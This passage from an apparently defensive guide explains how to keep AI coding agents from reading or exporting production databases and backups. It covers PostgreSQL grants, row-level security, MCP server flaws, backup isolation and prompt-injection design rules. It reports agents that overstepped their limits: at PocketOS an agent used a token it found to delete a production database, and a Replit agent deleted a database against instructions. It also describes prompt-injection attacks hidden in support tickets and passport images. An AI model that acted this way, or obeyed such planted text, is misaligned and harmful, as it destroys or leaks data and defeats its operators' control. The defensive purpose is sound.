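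Vendors' manuals and MITRE's entries warn about several omissions from the inventory, though there seems to be no published count of which are most common. One is a permission attached to the data instead of to the agent. Securosis' *Accidentally Expose All Your Stuff on S3 with a Bucket Policy* explains that a bucket's own policy can give a role access even if the role has no storage permissions. A reviewer who read only the agent's role would wrongly conclude that the agent could not open the nightly backup. The inventory therefore has to record the permissions on both the role and the bucket.

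Inventories also tend to overlook that the database server can send data itself. AWS's *Determining who can connect to your Amazon RDS DB instance* states that a new database server blocks all inbound connections by default but allows outbound traffic to every destination. Reviewers may check only the strict inbound rules. Tightening the outbound rules is a partial fix because, according to AWS's *Controlling access with security groups*, they apply only when the database server acts as a client.

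Temporary permissions often outlast the job that needed them. Google Cloud's export instructions end with a step to revoke the server's storage role if it is no longer needed. Nothing stops working if an administrator forgets this step, so the role can remain for years. Access can also be too broad from the start. MITRE observes that companies often mistakenly leave cloud databases, including RDS, open to all users or even to the public.

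The hardest entries to complete are for credentials that nobody gave the agent. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists places where an agent's tools might find them, including shared documents, code repositories, email and chat. The example company can use the agent's own level of access to search those places for keys. Each key it finds may add permissions to the agent's rows. The company should delete the key from the place where it was found and also replace it, because someone may already have copied it.

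## Limiting what the agent can read and export

Every exfiltration route in the inventory starts with a permission, either to read data or to make another machine send it. Removing that permission closes the route whatever the agent's motive, so a company should set the agent's permissions before it spends money on firewalls and alarms. Removing permissions is difficult because someone gave the agent its access for work they still want done.

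### How close to production the agent needs to be

The safest choice is to give the agent no production access. Most coding work needs only the database's structure and enough rows to run tests. An administrator can use pg_dump to export the table definitions without any data. As Lahjouji and Colaco point out, table and column names still reveal what an organisation records about people, but most firms can accept that disclosure.

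A program can fill the tables with invented customers. A thief gains nothing from this synthetic data, but it rarely reproduces the odd records that cause real faults. A masked copy is closer to production because it keeps the real records and replaces the identifying values. Each value gets the same replacement every time, so a customer's orders still match the customer. Masking tends to fail in free-text columns, where support staff may have typed a phone number, and in combinations such as a postcode, a birth date and a job title that together identify one person. Heavier masking makes the copy less useful, so a company has to decide how much to mask.

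The job that makes the masked copy has to read all the original data, so it should run under its own account and finish before the agent can open the copy. Many test databases are unmasked copies of production. way0utwest expects agents to find security holes such as production data in a less secure test system.

A read replica is a second, read-only server that continuously copies the main one. It protects the live product from slow queries and accidental writes, but it doesn't prevent theft, because the example company's replica would hold the same 400 GB as the original. PostgreSQL can also replicate only chosen tables to another server, which limits what an agent could take from that copy.

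If the agent must see live records, the company can give it views, which are stored queries that show only selected columns and rows. Direct access to the tables should be the last resort. A company can combine these options, for example by using synthetic data for everyday coding and a few views for investigating production faults.

### Why a read-only account can copy everything

Read-only mode blocks one way of sending data out, but it does not prevent theft, because copying requires only read access. The support-ticket attack on Supabase's server depended on the agent writing its reply to the database, and Willison (2025) notes that a read-only connection removes that channel. He still calls the remaining risk enormous, since the agent may have other tools that can export data.

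In PostgreSQL, "read-only" may also be weaker than it sounds. An administrator can make every new transaction read-only by default, but *default_transaction_read_only*, a page on the PostgreSQL settings reference site postgresqlco.nf, calls this "not really a security setting" because anyone can revoke it in their own session. The setting is useful against accidents, but the firm limits are the account's grants, the rights an administrator has given it on particular tables.

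A grant can cover a whole table or only some columns. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a table of user accounts in which ordinary users may read every column except the password hashes. If one of them queries the whole table, the database refuses. Grants are the simplest limit to check because they involve no conditions. They usually go wrong when an administrator hastily grants read access to all tables in one command and nobody revisits it.

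### Views and row-level security

A view lets an account read part of a table without any rights on the table itself. According to PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges*, the database normally checks the view owner's permissions on the underlying table, not the reader's. Views reliably hide columns, but they reliably hide rows only if the administrator sets the security_barrier option. Without it, PostgreSQL may run a function supplied by the reader on rows before the view filters them out. The option is off by default because it can make queries much slower.

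Even with the option on, a reader may infer something about the hidden rows from how long queries take. PostgreSQL's manual says it is probably unwise to grant any access where such inferences are a concern. That is too strict for most companies, because query times give hints about quantities and common values, while the main risk is that someone copies the customer table.

Row-level security puts the filter on the table instead. Once an administrator turns it on, the database shows an account only the rows that a policy permits, or no rows if the table has no policy. PostgreSQL exempts superusers (accounts that skip permission checks), accounts with the BYPASSRLS attribute and, normally, the table's owner. Development teams often run their software under the account that created the tables. An agent that uses that account's connection string would see every row, regardless of the policies.

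A view can also bypass row-level security. It usually reads a table with the rights of the view's owner, and row-level security normally doesn't apply to a table's owner. If the same account owns both, an agent using the view sees rows that the policies would otherwise hide. The administrator can put the row filter in the view, set security_barrier, and keep row-level security on the table in case somebody later grants the agent direct access.

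Row-level security also has smaller leaks. Checks for duplicate values bypass it, so an account that can add rows may learn that a particular value, such as an email address, already exists. A policy that looks up permissions in another table can briefly apply outdated permissions while someone is changing them.

### How pg_dump behaves under row-level security

By default, pg_dump stops with an error rather than filtering rows if the account cannot bypass the policies on a table it tries to copy. Stephen Frost, a PostgreSQL developer, gave two reasons for this on the project's mailing list: a filtered dump could be incomplete, and running the policies could run a function that an untrusted user had written. An option makes pg_dump export only the rows the account can see instead.

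Missing grants also stop pg_dump. Champion's *pg_dump needs SELECT privileges on irrelevant extension table* describes a dump that failed because the account could not read one table, even though the dump would not have included that table's contents. pg_dump also does not copy the contents of views, so an agent with access only to views cannot use it to take the data.

This default hinders an agent that uses the usual tool, but the agent can still run ordinary queries on whatever its account can read, as the intruder's agent did in the case that Sysdig recorded. A complete nightly dump requires an account that can read every table and bypass every row-level security policy, so a company that makes backups this way always has at least one credential with that access. The agent must not be able to read that credential or the backups made with it.

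### Built-in roles that defeat narrow grants

A few of PostgreSQL's built-in roles make careful grants pointless. Only row-level security limits what an account with pg_read_all_data can read, and PostgreSQL's manual suggests that administrators who use row-level security may wish to add BYPASSRLS to accounts with this role. That is reasonable for a backup account but not for an agent's, because it removes the one remaining limit on what the account can read.

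Another role, pg_read_server_files, lets an account read any file on the server that the database software can read, which could include the database's own files or a dump left on the same disk. Like pg_execute_server_program, which lets an account start programs on the server, this role does not appear in a list of table grants, so a reviewer has to check role memberships separately, including those the account inherits through other roles.

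### Row caps and time limits

A company can use grants to control which rows an agent can read, and a cap to try to limit how many. PostgreSQL has no setting for the number of rows an account may read, so the company has to put the cap in the MCP server or in another program between the agent and the database. An agent that also has the database password can bypass the cap by connecting to the database directly.

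A cap on the rows each query returns does little by itself. Suppose the example company's customer table has 4 million rows and its MCP server returns at most 1,000 rows per query. An agent could read the whole table in 4,000 queries, which would take about 13 minutes at five queries a second. With a cap of 5,000 rows a day, it would take 800 days. The limit should therefore apply to the total an agent reads over time, and it should count bytes as well as rows because one row can hold a lot of text.

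PostgreSQL can abort any statement that runs too long. pgEdge's *Client Connection Defaults*, a copy of a chapter of PostgreSQL's manual, says this limit is off by default and applies to each statement separately. The customer table is 2 GB compressed and perhaps 8 GB uncompressed, and the uncompressed data would take just over a minute to transfer over the developer's connection. A 30-second limit would stop a single query for the whole table but not a series of smaller ones. postgresqlco.nf also says ordinary users can change the limit, so an agent that writes its own SQL could lift it. Time limits are worth setting to stop runaway queries, but they are a poor defence against theft.

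### Limits in the MCP server

MCP servers often add their own limits, such as accepting only read-only queries. Whether such a limit holds depends on whether the database enforces it or only the server does.

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, a sample for developers to use or copy, ran each query in a read-only transaction, which blocks changes to the database. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that a crafted request could get out of the read-only transaction, after which only the database account's permissions limited what it could do. The flaw was in the first release, on 19 November 2024, and another researcher reported it eight days later. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the server as not ready for production use, but never published a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package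 about 21,000 times a week.

The flaw added little to the risk of theft, since the server already let an agent read whatever its account could read. It mattered because a company that had connected an administrator's account, trusting the server to prevent harm, had given the agent an administrator's powers.

Similar flaws have kept appearing. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* records one in another database server for agents, and Forkast reported one in Postgres MCP Pro in September 2026. According to the vendor blog post *MCP Servers for SQL* from Draxlr, the security researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways past read-only mode in 14 servers. The post dates Datadog's study eight months too late, so its figure of 14 is worth checking against Hildebrand's own articles.

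Two flaws in AWS's PostgreSQL server show how much the privileges of its database account matter. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), dated 4 September, describes a filter that failed to block some commands that change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that crafted text could make the database run operating-system commands. The second flaw affected only companies that ran their own PostgreSQL and had connected the server through a superuser or an account with pg_execute_server_program. Companies that had connected it through an account without those privileges were safe from the second flaw even before AWS released the fix.

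AWS calls a dedicated database role with minimal privileges "the strongest control" and says never to connect as a superuser or as the main administrator account that comes with its managed databases. It recommends granting read access only to the schemas (named groups of tables) that the agent needs. Access to a whole schema may still be too broad if it contains the customer table.

Some servers don't let the agent write SQL. Microsoft (2026) describes one that exposes only the tables, views and fields that an administrator has listed for the caller's role. But the simplified starter example in the same post gives every permission on a customer table to callers who have not logged in, so a team that copied it unchanged would get little of that protection. Bytebase, which sells a competing product, accepts that a fixed set of reviewed queries is a real security boundary, but warns that ready-made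 tools for running any SQL may lack a row limit, a time limit or a read-only mode.

To find out which limits the database itself enforces, a reviewer can consider what the agent's account could read through an ordinary database client. The agent could read the same data if the MCP server's restrictions failed.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

None of these limits works if the agent logs in as the developer. It needs its own account, with its own grants, so that the company can restrict or close it without locking out a person. *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends treating every agent as a privileged identity and never sharing its credentials with people. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point says each agent should also have its own audit trail. With one account per agent,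 an investigator who finds a strange query knows which agent's credential to look into. All the agents' accounts can inherit their grants from one shared role, so the company doesn't have to maintain separate lists of grants.

Credentials should also expire soon after they are issued, so that old copies are useless. If a developer pastes a one-hour token into a script in January, an agent that finds the script in April cannot use the token. A one-hour limit does not stop a theft in progress, because the example company's connection can carry 450 GB in an hour, more than four times the size of the nightly backup.

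Finding and replacing stray long-lived keys is a start, but developers will leave new ones. A more durable fix is to run the agent in a container or under an operating-system account that cannot open the developer's files, and to use logins that leave no key on the disk.

### PocketOS and the domain token

The deletion at PocketOS, a car-rental software start-up, is the best-documented case of an agent using a key that nobody meant to give it. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, and the company's cloud provider, Railway, replied soon after.

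Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It had no token for that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task.

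Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed changes to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent deleted the production database with one request. This took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not require confirmation. PocketOS's Railway backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and he spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

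Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately until Railway added the same delay.

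Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that users could create tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single project and environment, though he conceded that the creation process did not make this choice obvious. He is probably right about the scopes, and a token limited to staging would have saved the database. But the tokens he lists limit where the holder can act, and he does not say that they also limit what the holder can do there. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data, which was Crane's main complaint.

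Crane also published the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. A language model's later explanation is generated text and weak evidence of why it acted. However, the confession does suggest that the agent had been given the rules, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested, and that they did not stop it. Crane concluded that the limits have to be in the token system and the provider's interface.

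Nobody has reported that any PocketOS data left the company, but the same excess authority could have been used to steal it. A Railway project holds variables, the settings that software reads when it starts, and these commonly include the database's address and password. An account-wide token could probably have read them. If the agent had copied the database instead of deleting it, Railway's new 48-hour delay would not have helped. A narrower token would have prevented both the deletion and the copying.

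### Making bulk export a job that a person approves

Some work, such as moving to a new supplier or answering an auditor, needs a large export. The company can allow this without giving the agent export permission by having a separate program run the export under a different account. The agent submits a request with the query and the reason. The program works out what the query would return and shows this to a person. If the person approves, the program runs exactly that query, writes the file to a destination the company has fixed in advance, and keeps a record.

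The separation matters because an agent that has permission to act can ignore an instruction to wait for approval. In July 2025, an agent from the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that he had told it not to proceed without human approval. The agent could still delete the database because it had permission to do so.

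To judge a request, the approver needs to see which tables and columns it covers, how many rows and bytes it would return, where the file would go, and who could open it there. The request should also state which task the export is for and when the company will delete the file. The program should calculate the figures itself, because the agent's description may be mistaken or may repeat hostile text that the agent has read. For example, an agent might describe a request as "Export recent orders for testing" when it would return 4 million rows, including email addresses, and the last export for the same purpose had only 2,000 rows.

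The agent must not be able to approve its own request. Crane demands a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. An agent that can send the deletion request can also supply the name, so only the text message meets his standard. Approval through a web page on the developer's machine may also fail if the agent can control the browser. Approval by a second person with a separate login is safer, and also protects against an intruder who has taken over the developer's account.

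Approval becomes routine when people have to give it too often. If the example company's agent asked before every query, a developer might see 60 requests a day, nearly all harmless, and would soon approve them without reading them. IANS advises requiring approval based on how much damage an action could do, not on the type of task. The company could let the agent run small queries within its grants without asking, and require approval only for exports that exceed 10,000 rows or contain personal details. That might come to two requests a week, few enough for a reviewer to read properly. For an export that recurs every month, the reviewer can approve the query and destination once, and the program can request approval again only if either changes or the size jumps.

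Managers can watch for approvals that arrive within a few seconds of the request, which is too soon for anyone to have read it. A request that nobody answers should expire unapproved.

### The example company's grants

The example company first stops its agent from using the developer's database account and the cloud token for managing databases. For everyday coding, the agent gets a test database of invented customers, where it can do anything. For production faults, it gets its own read-only account on a replica, with a credential that lasts an hour and views of the records attached to open support cases. It has none of the built-in roles described above, and its new cloud token lets it check whether the database is running but not create, export or share a snapshot.

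| Data | What the agent's account allows | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A view with customer number, country and subscription plan, for open cases only | Enough to match a customer to an order, and perhaps to recognise an unusual one |
| Orders | A view without addresses or payment details, for open cases only | Items, amounts and dates |
| Messages | Nothing | Any text a developer pastes into the task |
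| Password hashes, session tokens and keys | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone has left a key where the agent can find it |
| Database structure | No grant needed | The names of tables and columns, which PostgreSQL shows to every account by default |
| Test database | Full access | Invented records |
| Bulk exports | Permission to submit a request | Whatever an approver releases to it |

If 300 cases are open at a time, with four orders each, the agent can read 1,500 rows. These rows cover one customer in about 13,000 and don't include names or addresses. With 50 new cases a day, each from a different customer, an agent that kept everything it saw would collect records on about 18,000 customers in a year, or 0.45 per cent of the table.

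The daily cap of 5,000 rows has no effect now, because the views expose only 1,500 rows. The company keeps the cap in case someone hastily widens a view. It also enables row-level security on the underlying tables, with a policy for its own software and none for the agent, so the agent would still see no rows if someone mistakenly granted it access to the customer table.

Some faults will be impossible to diagnose from these views. For instance, diagnosing a bug in how the product prints addresses requires an address. In such cases, a developer can look at the record and describe the fault to the agent, or reproduce it with an invented customer. Both take longer than giving the agent the table, so these cases will create pressure to widen the grants. If the company adds a column to a view, it should set a date for removing it, since leaving it there will cause no errors to remind anyone.

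## Storing backups where the agent cannot read them

The new grants limit the example company's agent to 1,500 rows of the live database, but they don't apply to stored copies. If the company keeps 30 nightly backups and seven automated snapshots, it has 37 more copies of almost everything. An agent that can open any one of them can read the records of all 4 million customers. The company has to ensure that no credential the agent might obtain can open the backups, including the credentials of the developers it works for.

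### A separate account

An AWS account holds cloud resources and has its own users and permissions. The closest equivalents are a project in Google Cloud and a subscription in Azure. Within one AWS account, a role that can read all storage can also read any bucket added later. Reading a bucket in a different account requires permission from both accounts, so an administrator of one has no automatic access to the other. The example company can create a separate account for backups in which neither developers nor agents have a login. PocketOS lost its database and backups together because both were on one volume, and keeping both in one account could similarly let a thief reach both.

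Keeping backups in a separate account doesn't protect them if a single credential works in both accounts. Many companies have a deployment pipeline, a program that applies changes to all their accounts from files in a code repository. If a coding agent can edit those files and nobody reviews the edit, the pipeline could give the agent access to the backup account. Someone outside the development team should approve any change to that account.

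RDS keeps its automated snapshots in the same account as the database. The company can copy them to the backup account, but it also has to deny the agent any permission on the originals.

### A job that writes and a role that restores

The nightly backup job needs permission to add files to the backup bucket, but not to list, open, overwrite or delete them. If it can only add files, an intruder who takes over the job cannot read old backups, which may contain records that the company has since deleted. The intruder can still copy the current database, because the job has to read all of it to make a dump. The job should therefore run on its own machine, where the agent cannot run commands or find the job's database password.

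Permission to restore a backup is in effect permission to read it, because anyone who can restore a database to a server they control can set a new administrator password and query every table. The company needs a restore role that no agent can use and no person holds permanently. An engineer requests the role, a colleague approves the request from a separate login, and the permission expires after a few hours. AWS (2025) added a similar arrangement to its backup service, in which an approval team uses its own portal to authorise sharing backups with a clean recovery account.

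During an outage, engineers will want an agent's help with the restore. The agent can draft the steps and check the new server's settings without holding the role that can read the backups. A person can then run the restore.

### How encryption works, and when it doesn't help

When the nightly job uploads a file to be encrypted using a main key that the company manages, S3 gets a new data key from KMS, AWS's key service. KMS supplies two copies of the data key, one unencrypted and one encrypted under the main key, which stays inside KMS. S3 encrypts the file with the unencrypted copy, discards that copy, and stores the encrypted copy with the file.

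To decrypt the file later, S3 has to send the encrypted data key back to KMS. According to Amazon's sample policies for AWS organisations, S3 makes this request with the downloader's credentials, so KMS can check whether the downloader is allowed to decrypt. If they are, S3 delivers the decrypted file; otherwise the download fails.

Encrypting a backup does not stop an agent whose account can both read the bucket and use the key. The agent receives the file already decrypted, and any copy it uploads elsewhere is readable too. Encryption does protect against someone who steals the file from the provider's disks, because RDS encrypts its storage with AES-256, which has far too many possible keys to try.

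An audit that checks only whether backups are encrypted can miss that an agent is able to read them. S3 encrypts every new file by default with keys it manages. With these keys, anyone allowed to read a file needs no separate permission to decrypt it. The auditor should check which identities can decrypt the backups and whether an agent can use any of them.

The nightly job can also encrypt the file with a public key before uploading it. Decrypting the file requires the matching private key, which the company can keep offline. An agent with every permission in the backup account could then download all 100 GB but not read it. Public-key encryption also prevents the job from reading backups it has uploaded. With KMS encryption, only the bucket's permissions would prevent this, because S3 accepts a file that large only in parts, and uploading in parts requires permission to decrypt as well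 as encrypt.

A company that loses the private key loses every backup that key decrypts. Companies should keep two copies of the key in different places and test each by restoring a backup with it.

Permission to change a KMS key's policy is almost as powerful as permission to decrypt, because the holder can grant decryption to any account. Different people should therefore manage the keys and the backups. In one design AWS describes, a separate account holds the key and shares it with a recovery account when the company needs to restore.

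### Sharing encrypted snapshots on AWS

AWS does not let an owner share an encrypted snapshot publicly, or share one that uses the account's default key at all, according to AWS's *Sharing encrypted snapshots for Amazon RDS*. An owner can share a snapshot encrypted under a customer-managed key, which the customer creates and controls, but must also share the key. The recipient must then copy the snapshot under its own key before restoring it. AWS's *modify-snapshot-attribute* lists the same restrictions on public sharing and default keys for snapshots on EBS, Amazon's disk storage for virtual machines. These restrictions apply to companies that run PostgreSQL on their own cloud servers.

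The default encryption key prevents a company from sharing snapshots with its own separate backup account. To share them, the company will normally need a customer-managed key, and it then has to control who can use that key.

The default key is also a limited barrier to sharing snapshots. AWS documents how an owner can copy a snapshot from the default key to a customer-managed key and then share the copy. An agent that can copy snapshots, share them and manage keys has the permissions to do this. Denying it permission to create keys is not enough, because the customer-managed key can belong to another account. The company's rule that confines its roles to its own resources should therefore cover keys as well as buckets.

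### Blocking public snapshots

An owner can still make an unencrypted snapshot public, and people have published disk snapshots without realising what they contained. TechTarget's *Public snapshots pose significant Amazon EBS security risks* describes how a Croatian consultancy found more than 30 public snapshots of Jenkins, a program for building and testing software. A wider search turned up AWS credentials, API keys, genome sequences and proprietary source code. The article gives no total for the snapshots searched, so it does not show how common the mistake is, but outsiders evidently had little trouble finding exposed snapshots.

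AWS has since added a setting that blocks public EBS snapshots. It was off by default for every account when AWS (2023) announced it. AWS's *Block public access for Amazon EBS snapshots* describes two modes. One blocks only new public sharing, while the stricter one also hides snapshots that are already public. Those snapshots become public again if somebody turns the setting off, so the company should also remove the public permission from each of them.

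The setting applies to one region of one account unless the company uses a central policy to cover several. A ready-made central policy, AWS's *[CT.EC2.PV.7] Disallow all public sharing of Amazon EBS snapshots*, applies the stricter mode but lets lower-level units and accounts override it. Machine images, which can contain the same disks, need a separate block. An owner can still share a snapshot privately with a named account, which is the more likely route for a deliberate thief.

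Encrypted RDS snapshots cannot be shared publicly. Encrypting the current database does not encrypt its old snapshots, so the example company should check for any taken before it started using encryption.

### Forbidding sharing across an organisation

AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation and apply service control policies, which limit what anyone in a member account can do, including administrators. AWS's white paper on data perimeters recommends using such a policy to deny the actions that share RDS snapshots, EBS snapshots and machine images, with an exception for a privileged role if necessary. The policy has to name each action, and the white paper's list omits a separate action for database clusters that Amazon's sample policies include. A company that copied only the white paper's list would not block the sharing of Aurora snapshots, because Aurora databases run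 as clusters.

AWS's *SEC03-BP08 Share resources securely within your organization* notes that these policies do not apply to AWS's own services or to service-linked roles, which AWS creates so that its services can act for the customer. An agent that can configure such a service might use it to make a copy that the agent could not make itself. The policies also do not restrict the organisation's management account, so no agent should have a credential there.

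According to Google Cloud's *Manage disk snapshots*, moving a snapshot to another organisation involves creating a temporary disk from it in the original project, then making a snapshot of that disk in the destination project. A company can therefore concentrate on who has rights over its disks. The policy in Google Cloud's *Restrict identities with domain-restricted sharing* allows only identities from approved domains or organisations to receive roles on the company's resources.

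That policy prevents outsiders' logins from accessing the disks, but it may not stop the company's own agent from using someone else's project. Google Cloud's *Manage access to custom images* describes a constraint that seems better suited to that case, because it limits which projects may use the company's images and snapshots. Google Cloud advises customers to test the constraint after setting it. The same page explains how to share an image with every authenticated user of the service, so a review of public copies has to cover images too.

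On Azure, an identity with the right permission can create a link to a disk snapshot, and anyone with the link can download the snapshot until the link expires. An administrator can set a snapshot to block these downloads or allow them only over a private network, and can use Azure Policy to require these restrictions across subscriptions. Azure's managed PostgreSQL service does not let customers download its automatic backups, so a company should control who has permission to restore them to a new server. A company should confirm these details in Microsoft's current documentation.

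AWS's approach takes more upkeep, because the company has to find each service's sharing action and add any new ones. Google Cloud's rule on identities is broader, but a company that works with many outside contractors will need exceptions.

### A locked backup can still be stolen

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. A retention lock does the same for backups in a vault, a managed container for backups. Companies buy these products mainly to survive ransomware attacks, in which criminals destroy or encrypt data and demand payment, but neither limits who can read the backups.

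AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that stores backups in an account owned by AWS's backup service and always has a retention lock of at least seven days. The customer can share the vault with other AWS accounts, including accounts in other organisations, which can then restore the backups. Sharing is meant to help a company recover quickly in a clean account, but if misused, it could let an outsider restore a complete database. The retention lock would not prevent this, because the outsider would not need to alter or delete the backup.

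The approval team described above may not prevent this. AWS presents approval and direct sharing as separate options, and direct sharing requires only that someone has the right permissions and the other account accepts within 12 hours. A company that sets up an approval team should also deny direct sharing outside its organisation, using the condition AWS's sharing service provides for this.

AWS recommends encrypting these vaults with a key that AWS owns, so that the customer cannot lose access to the key in a disaster. This is sensible for recovery, but a customer-managed key adds another barrier to theft, because the other account needs permission to use the key as well as access to the vault. AWS advises customers who choose this option to keep the key in a separate organisation dedicated to recovery. The example company should use a customer-managed key, kept this way, if it can look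 after the key reliably. It must decide before creating the vault, because it cannot change the key afterwards.

A lock also keeps records that the company has erased from the live database, for up to 35 days if the vault keeps each backup that long. A longer lock gives the company more time to notice damage and recover, but leaves more old records to steal. The company should base the lock period on how long it might take to notice a fault, not simply choose the maximum.

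### Forgotten copies

A restore test creates a complete, readable database on a new server, perhaps with a temporary password and looser network rules than production. If nobody deletes the server afterwards, an agent may find it. The example company can run its tests in a separate recovery account and count a test as finished only after the engineer deletes the restored database.

Developers also download backups to their laptops to investigate faults. If a coding agent is running on the laptop and the file is unencrypted, the agent can read it without any cloud permission. The company can search laptops for large files with names typical of database dumps, and check storage access logs to see who has downloaded backups. A staging database restored from a production backup needs the same protection as the backup, unless a masking job has replaced the customers' details.

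Backups may also last longer than intended. Blink's *Securing Publicly Accessible Amazon RDS Snapshots* notes that manual RDS snapshots, unlike automated backups, do not expire automatically. An engineer who takes one before a risky change in January may leave a full copy of the database in the account for years. Write-once storage in S3 keeps old versions of files, so an ordinary deletion only hides a backup. The company needs a separate rule to remove old versions once their locks expire. Google Cloud's snapshots record only changes since the previous snapshot, and later ones may depend on earlier data, so deleting a snapshot does not necessarily delete all its data.

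The company can make all encrypted copies of a backup unreadable, including copies it has not found, by destroying the key. It could use a new key each year and destroy the old one when it no longer needs any backup encrypted with it. This would not affect a copy that somebody had already decrypted.

### The example company before and after

At first, the company keeps everything in one account. Developers can read all the storage, use the keys and manage the snapshots. The agent works with a developer's credentials, so it can do the same. The company then creates separate accounts for backups, keys and recovery. The nightly job encrypts each dump with a public key before uploading it. AWS's backup service copies snapshots to the backup account, and an organisation-wide policy forbids anyone else from sharing them.

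In the table, each cell gives the position before the changes and then after them. "New" means that the identity did not exist before.

| Identity | Read a backup | Decrypt it | Copy it | Share it with another account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes → no | Yes → no | Yes → no | Yes → no |
| Developers | Yes → no | Yes → no | Yes → no | Yes → no |
| Nightly backup job | Yes → no, only adds new files | Yes → no, has only the public key | Yes → no | No → no |
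| AWS's backup service | New → only to make copies | New → only to make copies | New → to the backup account | New → only as copying requires |
| Production administrators | Yes → snapshots in the production account only | Yes → those snapshots only | Yes → within the production account only | Yes → no |
| Key administrators | New → no | New → no, but can change who may use a key in KMS | New → no | New → no |
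| Restore role, with a colleague's approval | New → yes | New → yes | New → to the recovery account only | New → no |

Production administrators keep their access to local snapshots because they may need to undo a bad change quickly. They can already read the live database, so removing their snapshot access would slow recovery without protecting much. But an agent running under an administrator's login would have the same access, so administrators should not start coding agents under that login.

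The table covers only the backups that the company knows about. Suppose its first search finds two dumps on laptops, an unmasked staging database and 11 manual snapshots. The new accounts don't protect the dumps or the staging database. The sharing ban covers the snapshots, but production administrators can still restore all 11. The company deletes the dumps and replaces the staging data with invented customer records. It keeps the one snapshot that an engineer can justify, sets a date for deleting it, and deletes the other ten now.

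## Making an attempted export less likely

Tighter permissions and separate storage limit what an agent could take if it tried to export data. Other defences make it try less often. A company can keep hostile text away from the agent, avoid giving it a dangerous combination of powers, check each action before it runs, or rely on the model to refuse. These defences matter most where the agent still has access, such as the 1,500 rows that the example company's agent can read and any stray key the company has missed.

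### How a stored record becomes an instruction

A support ticket stored in a database becomes an instruction only when an agent reads it, as Park explains in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written for TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. A firewall that inspects the ticket on arrival has no malicious code to block, because the ticket is an ordinary message. A customer could file it on Monday, and the agent might not act on it until Thursday.

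In 2025, a team called General Analysis demonstrated an attack on Supabase's server that worked this way. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports that the coding tool Cursor was using an account that bypassed row-level security, and that the developer in the scenario only asked it to list the latest tickets. In September 2025, Supabase wrote that nobody had reported a real customer losing data this way.

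TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a similar test on an agent that sorted support tickets. Text in one ticket led the agent to read a table of login tokens and API keys, then post them in a comment visible to the customer. This took only two database calls. The agent connected to the database through a packaged copy of Anthropic's flawed reference server, so the supposed read-only mode did not stop it from writing the comment.

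In another of TrendAI's tests, an agent extracted details from customers' passports. Hidden text in one passport image led it to copy other customers' details into the attacker's own record, which the attacker could view on a confirmation page. The person uploading the passport could see only one record, but the agent could read and write the whole database. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* notes that row-level security limited to the current customer would have prevented this leak, whatever instructions the hidden text contained.

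The example company's views remove most hostile text as a side effect, because a customer can't write instructions in an order date or in a country chosen from a list. The risk returns when a developer pastes a customer's message into a task or someone adds a free-text column, such as delivery notes, to a view.

### Separating private data, untrusted text and outbound channels

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents theft by prompt injection. Willison doubts products that promise to detect such attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through.

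Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three powers in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta's version of the last power includes changing anything as well as sending data, so the rule also covers an agent tricked into deleting a database.

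Each way of following the rule makes the agent less useful. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the customer's details has to ask before it makes a booking. A research assistant can browse freely but has no access to private accounts. A coding agent that can change production systems has a filter that lets through only material from trusted authors, and a person has to review anything the filter wrongly blocks. Meta accepts that some work people want from agents, such as background jobs with nobody available to approve actions, will not fit the rule easily.

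Untrusted text is hard to keep away from a coding agent because outsiders write much of the documentation, error reports and software packages it reads. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison argues that the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to restrict without making the agent far less useful. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests but does not try to keep hostile text out. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the mode removes some functionality and is not meant for everyone.

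The example company could run two kinds of session. In a fault session, the agent has the customer views and any messages the developer pastes in, but it can connect only to the replica and the model provider. In a coding session, it has internet access, and the only database it can use is the test database. If the agent needs a library's documentation while studying a live record, the developer has to switch to a coding session and describe the fault there. At ten minutes a switch and six switches a week, this takes an hour a week. The developer, not the agent, should write the description, because hostile text in a ticket could influence the agent's summary.

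Meta also allows an agent to change capabilities during a session. It can browse the web first, then permanently lose outbound access before it opens private data. The agent may still have hostile instructions in its context, but it can no longer send anything out.

### Designs that track where data came from

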